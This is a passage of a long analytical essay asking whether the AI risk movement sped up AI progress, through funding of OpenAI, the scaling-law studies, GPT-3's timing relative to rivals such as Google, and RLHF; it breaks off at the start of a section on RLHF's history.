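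### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Moskovitz, announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, shortly before Musk stopped paying. It promised $10 million a year for three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

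Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety, and that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, and the foundation proposed general support in response. The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

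The grant came more than a year after OpenAI opened, so it can't have been necessary for the founding, but it might have helped OpenAI survive. Each annual payment of $10 million equaled about 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. The whole grant would have paid for about seven months at the 2018 rate. OpenAI ended 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million. Without the first two payments, its liabilities would have exceeded its assets by about $18 million, unless it had cut spending or found the money elsewhere.

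OpenAI could probably have found the money elsewhere. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have accepted investors several months earlier than it did. Altman reported in September 2017 that Karnofsky was irked by the plan for a for-profit company and had hinted at a larger gift if OpenAI remained a non-profit. The grant may therefore have delayed OpenAI's commercial shift, although it also paid for research in the meantime.

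### How Microsoft came to invest

By early 2017, OpenAI's leaders no longer thought donations would be enough. They had concluded from training a system to play the video game Dota 2 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing (OpenAI (2024)). Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000.

Cloud companies had been selling OpenAI some of its computing at a discount. Amazon sold it $50 million worth for $10 million, and Microsoft won the business in 2016 with a similar offer, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. Microsoft mostly wanted publicity for its cloud service. When Altman asked in 2017 for computing worth about $300 million at list prices, the executive in charge of the service replied that the deal would have to bring in more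 than $500 million in extra revenue (Windows Central). Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google, the company it had been founded to compete with, to buy the computing for its Dota project.

Microsoft's executives were unimpressed by OpenAI's research. The company's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Musk had also lost hope by then. He left the board that February, and in December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at 0% unless it got billions of dollars a year immediately.

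Scott changed his mind because of Google. In June 2019 he wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive when the AI laboratories were competing at games (Nadella and Scott 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Microsoft had needed about six months to copy BERT, a Google language model with 340 million weights, even though Google had published the design. Models like BERT had already improved Google Search by ten percentage points on one measure of how well it answered questions. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, and was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief as a good explanation of why he wanted the OpenAI deal.

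Altman had meanwhile created a company under the non-profit's control that could accept investment but limited investors' returns. Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion, more than seven times what the non-profit received in contributions from 2016 to 2020. That made up 85% of the new company's funding, so other investors had supplied less than $200 million.

### Where the billion would have gone

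Scott's worry came mainly from Google's language models, so Microsoft would probably have had the same worry without OpenAI. Gates argued for spending the money within Microsoft instead, according to Nadella's deposition, but Nadella and Scott decided that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising.

Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams (GeekWire). Those teams would have had more computing without OpenAI, so not all of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI should count as extra money for AI.

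But Microsoft's teams would have started from a weak position. Scott described the core deep learning groups as very small, with limited ambitions, and warned that even if they were given resources, they would have to learn how to scale up. They also served products such as Bing, for which matching BERT was more important than building a huge general model. A reasonable guess is that Microsoft would have taken one to three years longer to turn the same money into comparable models. The delay would more likely have been at the shorter end if Nadella had hired an experienced team from elsewhere.

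Another laboratory might also have got the money, if there had been one to invest in. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to fund OpenAI, but in March 2018 Altman had told a colleague of Musk's that four or five large companies were interested in investing with capped returns. Both men may have been exaggerating, but if several companies were interested in 2018, Microsoft would have been easier to replace than OpenAI.

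### If nobody had been afraid

OpenAI may not have been founded without fear of AI risk. Even with that fear, Altman nearly gave up on the idea. A non-profit with no product and below-market pay needed a cause, and the founders' cause was preventing Google from controlling AGI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could name only two leading industry groups that were openly trying to build AI with transformative effects, OpenAI and DeepMind, plus a possible third, the startup Vicarious. If ambition and curiosity were enough to create such laboratories, there should have been more of them by then. But OpenAI may have attracted people who would otherwise have started their own.

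On the other reading, a similar startup would have appeared a year or two later. Altman invested in startups for a living, and technology companies were bidding hard for AI researchers. Investors were keen by January 2018. Musk had a commercial reason to want an AI laboratory because Tesla was working on self-driving cars. Sutskever wanted to build AGI, and someone could have offered him the chance.

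Without the warnings, the OpenAI of December 2015 probably would not have existed, because its first donor's support and its public purpose both depended heavily on fear of AI. It seems more likely than not that a well-funded startup with some of the same people would have existed by 2017 or 2018. It would have had to pay full salaries and might have faced pressure to sell products. But it would have had investors from the beginning, whereas the real OpenAI took about two years to raise its first billion after discovering that it needed billions. A laboratory founded two years late could therefore have been less than two years behind by 2019.

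That estimate assumes DeepMind exists. Much of Musk's fear was about DeepMind, which might have started late or not at all without the movement's network. Google would still have had Google Brain, but that team was working on better products, so it would have been a much less alarming rival.

The chance of losing OpenAI therefore depends on whether DeepMind existed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the network DeepMind had a 60% chance of existing by 2015, and that a laboratory like OpenAI had a 50% chance of following if DeepMind existed but only 20% if it didn't. The chance that both would be missing is then 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Treating the two as independent would give only about 25%. The difference matters because the delay would probably be longest if both were missing, since neither could make up for the other's absence.

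## Would others have found that larger models work better?

Ilya Sutskever's hunch that neural networks would keep improving with more data was enough to start AlexNet, because the experiment needed only two gaming graphics cards. A training run that costs millions of dollars needs a stronger argument. Scaling laws provide one by letting developers estimate a large model's performance from small models. OpenAI published the best-known study of these laws in January 2020, and four of its ten authors helped found Anthropic a year later. If nobody else would have worked out the laws for years, the AI risk movement may have sped up AI by contributing knowledge as well as money.

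### What the formula predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word-fragment. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next, and average this over a long test text. The result is the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights. When training text was plentiful, the loss *L* depended on the number of weights *N* in a simple way:

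*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Doubling the weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's original size. GPT-3, which came out four months later, had 175 billion weights, about 117 times as many as the largest model in the study. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for the study's largest model and 1.60 for one the size of GPT-3. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next fragment would rise from about 10% to about 20%.

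Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The formulas make progress predictable, but the small exponents mean that it requires large increases in text or compute. Halving the loss by adding compute takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The formulas must also fail eventually, because they let the loss fall towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly.

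### Baidu's curves

Baidu had published curves of this kind two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading network designs for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They split each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and looked for the model size that gave the lowest error on each subset. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

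Outside the smallest datasets, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponent differed a lot between tasks:

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | −0.066 | 14% |
| Language modelling, characters | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation, German to English | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image recognition (ImageNet, best guess wrong) | −0.309 | 51% |

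Better designs moved a curve down without making it steeper. A company could therefore compare designs on a small dataset, then estimate how much data and computing it would need to reach a given accuracy, which is what Baidu wanted to do. Hestness and colleagues wanted to quantify what they described as an already widespread belief that larger models and more data would lead to better products.

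Power laws were not new either. Theorists had derived them for simple networks by 1992, although with steeper exponents, and a 2001 study of a language task with up to a billion words of text seems to show one too.

### Amodei at Baidu

Dario Amodei is a link between Baidu's work on scaling and OpenAI's. He joined Baidu's speech team in late 2014, and has said in interviews that he first noticed scaling there. The speech models kept improving as the team made them larger, added recordings and trained them for longer. He describes this as an informal impression, but the team also measured part of it. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper, with Amodei as first author, in which the errors of a speech model with 68 million weights fell as a power of the amount of data.

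Amodei also had close ties to the movement through Open Philanthropy, but he probably learned more about scaling from Baidu than Baidu learned from him. The company's first Deep Speech paper, which he did not co-write, already had "Scaling up" in its title when Clark (2014) discussed it that December in *speech recognition is about to get frighteningly good*. In an undated article for NVIDIA, Baidu's speech team wrote that deep learning had succeeded "because it scales well".

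### What OpenAI added

Baidu's study left open how error depends on model size and data together. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues answered that question in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. Their basic formula has separate terms for model size and data, the same form that Ho and colleagues later used to measure progress in methods.

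Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their full version by fitting it to small models and predicting the results of larger ones. On ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia text, they fitted it to models up to a sixteenth of full size, trained on up to an eighth of the data, and their predictions for the rest were off by less than 5% on average. They worked at MIT, three other universities and a startup, and said they wanted to help researchers design networks without expensive trial and error. Nothing in their paper or Baidu's suggests a link to the AI risk movement.

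But their largest language model had only 41 million weights. OpenAI's models were up to 37 times larger, and most of them used the Transformer design. OpenAI also asked how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into making the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

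Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led this work, and Amodei guided it. All three later helped found Anthropic, as did their co-author Tom Brown. This suggests that they cared about AI risk by 2021, but it doesn't show that concern about risk led them to study scaling. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and physicists often look for power laws.

### DeepMind's correction

OpenAI's advice about model size turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a partial replication, DeepMind's researchers estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways, one of which was to train models of several sizes with the same compute and see which did best. They found that the two should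 grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with as much compute as its earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the text. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It also beat GPT-3 and a 530-billion-weight model from Microsoft and Nvidia. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 word-fragments of text per weight. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two per weight. The same source attributes OpenAI's mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training instead of from finished runs.

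OpenAI's paper may therefore have sped up progress by giving developers a reason to build large models, but slowed it by giving them a rule that made them waste compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the better rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7, which roughly indicates how much was wasted.

The mistake lasted 26 months even though several companies were spending millions of dollars on models too large for their training text, which is a reason to doubt that anyone else would have found DeepMind's rule immediately. But the experiment was conceptually simple, and every developer had a financial reason to run it. Without DeepMind, a delay of six months to two years seems reasonable.

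### The Transformer

Scaling language models would have cost much more without the Transformer, which came from Google's work on translation. The best translation systems before it were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary in a list of numbers. It can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work goes unused. Information about early words also tends to fade from the summary.

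Researchers in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal had eased the second problem in 2014 with a method called attention, which lets the network use every word of the original sentence as it produces each word of the translation. In 2017 Google's team removed the running summary and relied on attention to connect the words.

For each word, a Transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word it can use, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results to get a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols, with the lists stacked into grids *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* as the length of each query, this is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*. During training, a GPU can do this for all the words at once.

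Other companies also wanted networks that processed words in parallel. In May 2017, a month before Google's paper, Facebook's researchers published a translation network that did this using convolutions and attention.

Recurrent networks would probably have worked too, though less efficiently. Hestness and colleagues found smooth power laws with LSTMs and another recurrent design, with almost identical exponents. Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs did just as well near the start of a passage but fell behind later on, where it helps to use information from much earlier. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If only recurrent networks had been available, researchers might have discovered scaling laws just as early but been much less tempted to act on them.

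The Transformer would almost certainly have appeared in 2017 even without AI risk advocacy, because Google Brain existed for commercial reasons and its researchers wanted better translation.

### How often somebody else finds it

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of multiple discovery in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, gathered more than 260 cases in 1961. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that discoveries with only one finder are the exception and need explaining.

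Such lists are a biased sample because their compilers look for multiples. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Brian Potter tried to avoid this problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* by starting with a list of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, whether or not they had several inventors. He found more than one serious attempt or workable description for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72, or 38%. That rate is high, but well below the "almost all" that Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, based on surveys of important technologies.

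Ordinary research is much less likely to be duplicated. Clancy reviews several studies and estimates that 2–3% of scientific papers report a result that someone else also finds independently. If the chance that somebody else publishes a missing result is 2–3% a year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years is 54–67%. For an important result, Clancy suggests that the yearly chance might be 10%, which reduces the 20-year figure to 12%, though the median wait would still be more than six years.

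The Cold War provides a rough test of these numbers. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation during it, and after it ended, a Soviet colleague helped one American with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries are robust but the more peripheral ones are not. The results most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

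Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, are more confident that breakthroughs are inevitable. They examined 12,564 influential papers and counted papers as making the same discovery if later work cited them in place of the same earlier paper. By this measure, a few breakthroughs had very many discoverers. But the measure depends on an index of "disruption" that *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects as too vague to be valid. Two papers can also replace the same source without making the same discovery.

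Merton was more cautious than his hypothesis suggests. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he noted that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. If fewer people work on a problem, its solution may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. For scaling laws, the number of interested laboratories therefore matters more than any general rate of multiple discovery.

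Several laboratories were interested in how performance changes with scale. Baidu published a study in December 2017, and Rosenfeld and colleagues published another 21 months later. If groups outside OpenAI had kept publishing such studies at random times, averaging one every 21 months, the median wait for the next would have been about 15 months (21 × ln 2). A single gap is very weak evidence for a rate, and the next study might not have covered compute. But language models were attracting more money and researchers every year, which should have shortened the wait.

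### A curve is not a budget

A company can know that larger models do better and still decide not to pay for one. In 2017 Baidu had the scaling curves, plenty of money and researchers who believed in scaling, but it did not train anything like GPT-3 in the next two years. Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need far more data to improve much, and that some training runs would take too long to be practical. An executive could have read their paper as a reason to spend the money on speech recognition, where ten times the data halved the errors.

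The loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Nobody could tell from the formula whether a model that gave the right fragment a 20% chance instead of 10% would write a usable essay or computer program. Specialists did notice Baidu's work, although Merton observed that a published discovery can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again. Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Shane Legg's doctorate, credited both Baidu and OpenAI in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) with quantifying the claim that "bigger is better". OpenAI's contribution may have been to state the result in terms of compute, which a company can buy, and then to act on it.

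### How much earlier the knowledge came

The movement probably did not speed up the spread of the general belief that larger models work better. Google's researchers held it in 2012, and Baidu's speech team did soon afterwards. The movement did not speed up the first broad measurements of this effect either, since Baidu published those without any visible help from the movement.

OpenAI's scaling study, which covered large Transformers and related loss to compute, probably came six to eighteen months earlier than it would have without the movement's labs. Google had the models, the chips and a strong interest in the answer, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had already published most of the mathematics. In a world missing only the warnings, the delay could have been even shorter. Amodei had seen scaling at Baidu and worked at Google before he joined OpenAI, so he might have run much the same study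 at Google.

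## Would another company have paid for a GPT-3 as early?

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after its scaling study. GPT-3 had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019. It could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. Google, Microsoft and Facebook had the money and the chips to build such a model, and Google had invented the Transformer. If one of them was about to build one anyway, OpenAI made little difference to when it arrived.

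### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's GPT models began as a new use for the Transformer, which Google had invented. According to Wink's (2025) notes on the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Google wanted the Transformer for search and translation, while Sutskever saw a network that could be scaled up. His colleague Alec Radford trained one to predict the text of a collection of books, and it seemed to pick up nuances of English.

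Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 160 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, which came only 15 months earlier. Compute for notable models has usually grown roughly 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 160-fold increase would take 3.4 years.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study, estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments raises the estimate to $49 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's non-profit spent in total in 2018. OpenAI could hardly have paid for that from donations, but it was about 5% of the $1 billion that Microsoft had promised.

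OpenAI could test the trend with relatively little compute before relying on it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion word fragments. Training the seven smaller models took about a seventh as much compute in total as training the largest.

### Thirteen models

The table lists the period's best-known large language models from outside China. The last column gives each developer's ties to the AI risk movement.

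| Date | Model | Developer | Weights (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Founders, donors |
| Sep 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | None found |
| Oct 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 | 3.3 × 10²² | Owns DeepMind |
| Jan 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Owns DeepMind |
| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | 1.6 × 10²² | Invested in OpenAI |
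| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Founders, donors |
| Jun 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 | 1.3 × 10²² | Owns DeepMind |
| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 3.7 × 10²³ | None found |
| Sep 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | 2.0 × 10²³ | None found |
| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing | Microsoft, Nvidia | 530 | 8.6 × 10²³ | Microsoft invested in OpenAI |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 6.3 × 10²³ | Founder, early investors |
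| Feb 2022 | LaMDA | Google | 137 | 3.6 × 10²³ | Owns DeepMind |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Owns DeepMind |

The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except the one for GShard, which comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Google's own teams are counted here as unconnected to AI risk advocacy, because they worked on language for commercial reasons and DeepMind ran its own projects.

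The number of weights in a model can be a poor guide to how much compute its training took. GShard, a translation model, had more than three times as many weights as GPT-3, but it used only a small fraction of them for each word fragment and took about a twentieth of the compute to train. Meena, a chatbot, was small but trained for a very long time.

### Turning a gap into a delay

As with a halved budget, the number of years a company needs to close a gap in compute is ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth). If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a fivefold gap takes ln 5 / ln 4.5, or about 1.1 years, to close. Those years are counted from the release of the company's own model, so the delay after GPT-3 is shorter if that model came out before GPT-3.

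| Starting point | Gap to GPT-3 | Time to close it | Date reached | Delay after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | 2.8-fold | 0.7 years | October 2020 | 4 months |
| T5 (Google) | 9.4-fold | 1.5 years | April 2021 | 11 months |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | 19-fold | 2.0 years | February 2022 | 20 months |
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 34-fold | 2.3 years | January 2022 | 20 months |

Meena was the largest model that an unconnected company had trained before GPT-3, so on this calculation OpenAI was only four months ahead.

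Four months is probably too short, because Google spent Meena's compute on something much narrower. At six operations per weight per fragment, Meena processed about 7 trillion fragments of text. Its training data was 40 billion words of social media conversation, so it must have gone through them more than a hundred times. This made a better chatbot, but a company doing this isn't that close to training a model 67 times larger on a broad sample of the internet. T5, which Google trained for a range of language tasks, is a fairer starting point and gives an estimate of 11 months.

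Google's later record also counts against the four-month figure. According to Epoch AI's data, Google's own teams published no model that used more compute than Meena until FLAN in September 2021. FLAN was a version of the network behind LaMDA. (Epoch AI's estimates for the two differ more than fivefold, but both are above GPT-3's.) Google therefore took 15 months after GPT-3's publication to publish a model on that scale, although it knew GPT-3 worked. It may have had one earlier, since its chief executive demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021.

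### After May 2020, everyone knew

In the first table, AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, passed GPT-3's compute after 14 months, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, came close a month later. But both companies already knew from GPT-3 that the money would buy something, so these gaps may understate how long another company would have taken to go first. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), quotes Norbert Wiener making the same point about the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the only secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to the answer.

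Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but didn't know how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictable the gains from scaling were. The study ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. Without GPT-3 as an example, a company would therefore probably have taken at least as long as the imitators did.

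GPT-3 could also have slowed some rivals down. A company that wanted a large language model could pay to use OpenAI's, and building the second one would bring less attention. Microsoft had less reason to build its own after investing in OpenAI. But several companies trained models of this size anyway, so GPT-3 probably encouraged rivals more than it slowed them.

### The case that it was a rare bet

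Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, published the best-known version of this argument soon after GPT-3 came out. He thought OpenAI's rivals had everything they needed except "the courage of their convictions". GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017, so the cost can't have been what stopped Google.

He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend millions on a speculative idea, and that it built models like GShard because it expected to use them in Google Translate. Google's other laboratory, DeepMind, in his view believed that AGI would need the right algorithms, which it was working out piece by piece with the brain as a guide. It would pay for scale once a method had solved a hard problem, but saw no need to gamble before then. OpenAI could not match DeepMind's budget or staff, so it had little to lose by betting that simple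 methods would keep improving with size.

The evidence before GPT-3 was also less encouraging than it looks now. Gwern was sympathetic to scaling, but he took the results of Meena, T5 and Turing-NLG as a sign that the gains were tailing off and that models beyond 100 billion weights might be hard to justify. Even GPT-3 impressed few people at first. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most people had considered it a disappointing paper and a waste of computing.

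Gwern also checked what rivals were doing. By 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced an ordinary model (one that uses all its weights for every word) larger than Turing-NLG, which was a tenth of GPT-3's size. But this shows only what companies had made public. DeepMind finished Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, that December and did not announce it for a year. So DeepMind, one of the two laboratories he thought lacked the vision, was probably already preparing Gopher when he checked.

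Hao reaches a similar conclusion from her reporting on OpenAI. She writes that everything the company did was "the opposite of inevitable", and credits Altman and the founding team with creating the demand for ever larger models. A Chinese researcher told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received $1 billion without a clear purpose. That may be true of startups, but Google is in Silicon Valley and didn't need an investor's permission.

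According to Wink's notes on the book, OpenAI was also less cautious than Google about data. It moved on to much broader sources of text, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and later transcripts of YouTube videos, which Google's own standards kept it from using. But caution about data can't explain why Google had no GPT-3, since Google had trained T5 on text from Common Crawl in 2019.

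### The chatbots Google kept to itself

Google's hesitation is easiest to see in how it handled its chatbots. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, republished from the *Wall Street Journal*, traces them to a side project that the engineer Daniel De Freitas started around 2018. He wanted a program that could hold a more natural conversation than any before it. The result was Meena, which Google did not announce until January 2020.

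Meena's developers wanted to let outsiders try it, at least in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because they thought Meena did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, joined the project, and the team gave the model more data and compute and renamed it LaMDA. From 2020, Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Google ran experiments but wouldn't offer a public demonstration. The chief executive asked both men to stay, but they left in late 2021 to start a chatbot company, Character.

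Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, blames these refusals on worries about public relations, according to Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler, and Google had a search business to protect. The AI risk movement's fear of catastrophe had little to do with the refusals. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, only in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

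Google paid to train Meena and then larger successors, so its caution about releasing models mainly affects when outsiders could have used a system like GPT-3. If Google had been alone in the field, such a model might have existed inside the company for years while the public, investors and other laboratories knew little about it. OpenAI therefore probably sped up the first public use of such a model more than the first training run.

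### The case that it was coming anyway

Shazeer's work at Google is a good reason to doubt that only OpenAI had people who believed in large language models. He wrote an internal memo predicting that the chatbot Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. He was respected enough to be heard, and the project got more compute after he joined. When Google wouldn't release the resulting chatbot, he left, and his new company, Character, had its own chatbots available in 2022. By then, though, Character's investors had seen what GPT-3 could do.

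Other companies were building larger models too. The largest ordinary language model went from GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in a year, with Nvidia and Google setting records in between. At that rate, somebody would have reached 175 billion in about February 2021, nine months after GPT-3. Nvidia had an obvious motive, since larger models meant more GPU sales. Microsoft's engineers were already working on software for training models with a trillion weights.

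But OpenAI helped to start that race. Nvidia based Megatron-LM on GPT-2's design, and Epoch AI describes even Meena as inspired by the GPT models. The trend up to February 2020 is some evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had never been founded, because without GPT-2, other companies might have kept to smaller models like BERT for longer.

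Falling costs would have limited how long the world waited for a model like GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that its final training run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of GPT-3's, and that its core team had 11 people instead of 25. Much of the saving came from Nvidia's newer chips. Meta could also use the settings that OpenAI had published, but Rethink Priorities estimates that such details save only about 8% of the compute. A laboratory without GPT-3 to copy could therefore have trained a similar model in 2022 for perhaps $2 million, plus the cost of its own experiments. A large company could have tried it at that price without believing strongly in scaling.

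### Telling the two apart

The most useful evidence would be Google's internal plans from before May 2020. If somebody had asked for the computing power to train a general model with 100 billion weights or more and Google's leaders had approved it, a model like GPT-3 was coming anyway. If they had turned the request down, or nobody had asked, Gwern is right about Google. Shazeer's memo is the closest public evidence, but the reported arguments are about releasing Meena, not the size of the next model. The date when DeepMind approved Gopher would also help, although DeepMind has its own ties to the movement.

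Another possible test is how fast companies scaled up image recognition, where OpenAI had not set the example. Epoch AI's data include two very large image models that Google trained, one from November 2019 with 2.6 × 10²² operations and one from June 2021 with 5.8 × 10²², so compute grew only about 1.7-fold a year. If Google's language models had grown that slowly after Meena, they would have reached GPT-3's compute in early 2022, about 20 months after GPT-3. The comparison weakly favours the rare-bet view, because larger image models may have been less useful, and GPT-3 may have led Google to shift computing away from them.

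Rivals' later models give more support to the view that another company would have paid for a GPT-3 soon anyway. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a much larger model in October 2021, and PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute the following April. Both came before ChatGPT, although Gwern had thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3. If PaLM was on the usual trend of 4.5-fold growth in compute a year, a model with GPT-3's compute was due in November 2020, so OpenAI was about six months early. But six months is probably an underestimate, because PaLM might also have come later if nobody had built GPT-3.

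Rethink Priorities also estimates six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months, for another developer to find the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3 if OpenAI had published neither. The estimate counts DeepMind as another developer. Finding the laws cost much less than building the model.

A delay of one to two years seems more likely if the company had no ties to the AI risk movement. Google took more than a year to publish a model of GPT-3's size, even though it had GPT-3 to learn from. A much longer delay is hard to believe, because the cost of training such a model had fallen so far by 2022. If OpenAI had never existed, there would have been no GPT-2 either, which might have added some months to the delay.

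## Did safety-minded researchers speed up AI through their own work?

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it had learned to continue text. A user who typed a question might get a list of similar questions instead of an answer. OpenAI fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which people in the AI risk movement had developed to make AI safer. Some of them also helped build GPT-3 and then founded Anthropic. The movement may therefore have sped up AI through its own research as well as through the labs it funded.

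### How RLHF works

RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. For a language model, people usually start by writing good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate these answers through ordinary supervised training. The model then writes several answers to each new request, and people say which they prefer.

People can't compare enough answers to train a large model directly, so developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model. This network gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

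*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*d*)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

In the last step, the language model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to increase is

*r* − β log(*p*/*p*₀)

where *r* is the score, *p* is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that it gave before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model tends to find strange text that the reward model overrates.

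RLHF's main advantage over imitation is that people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce themselves.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

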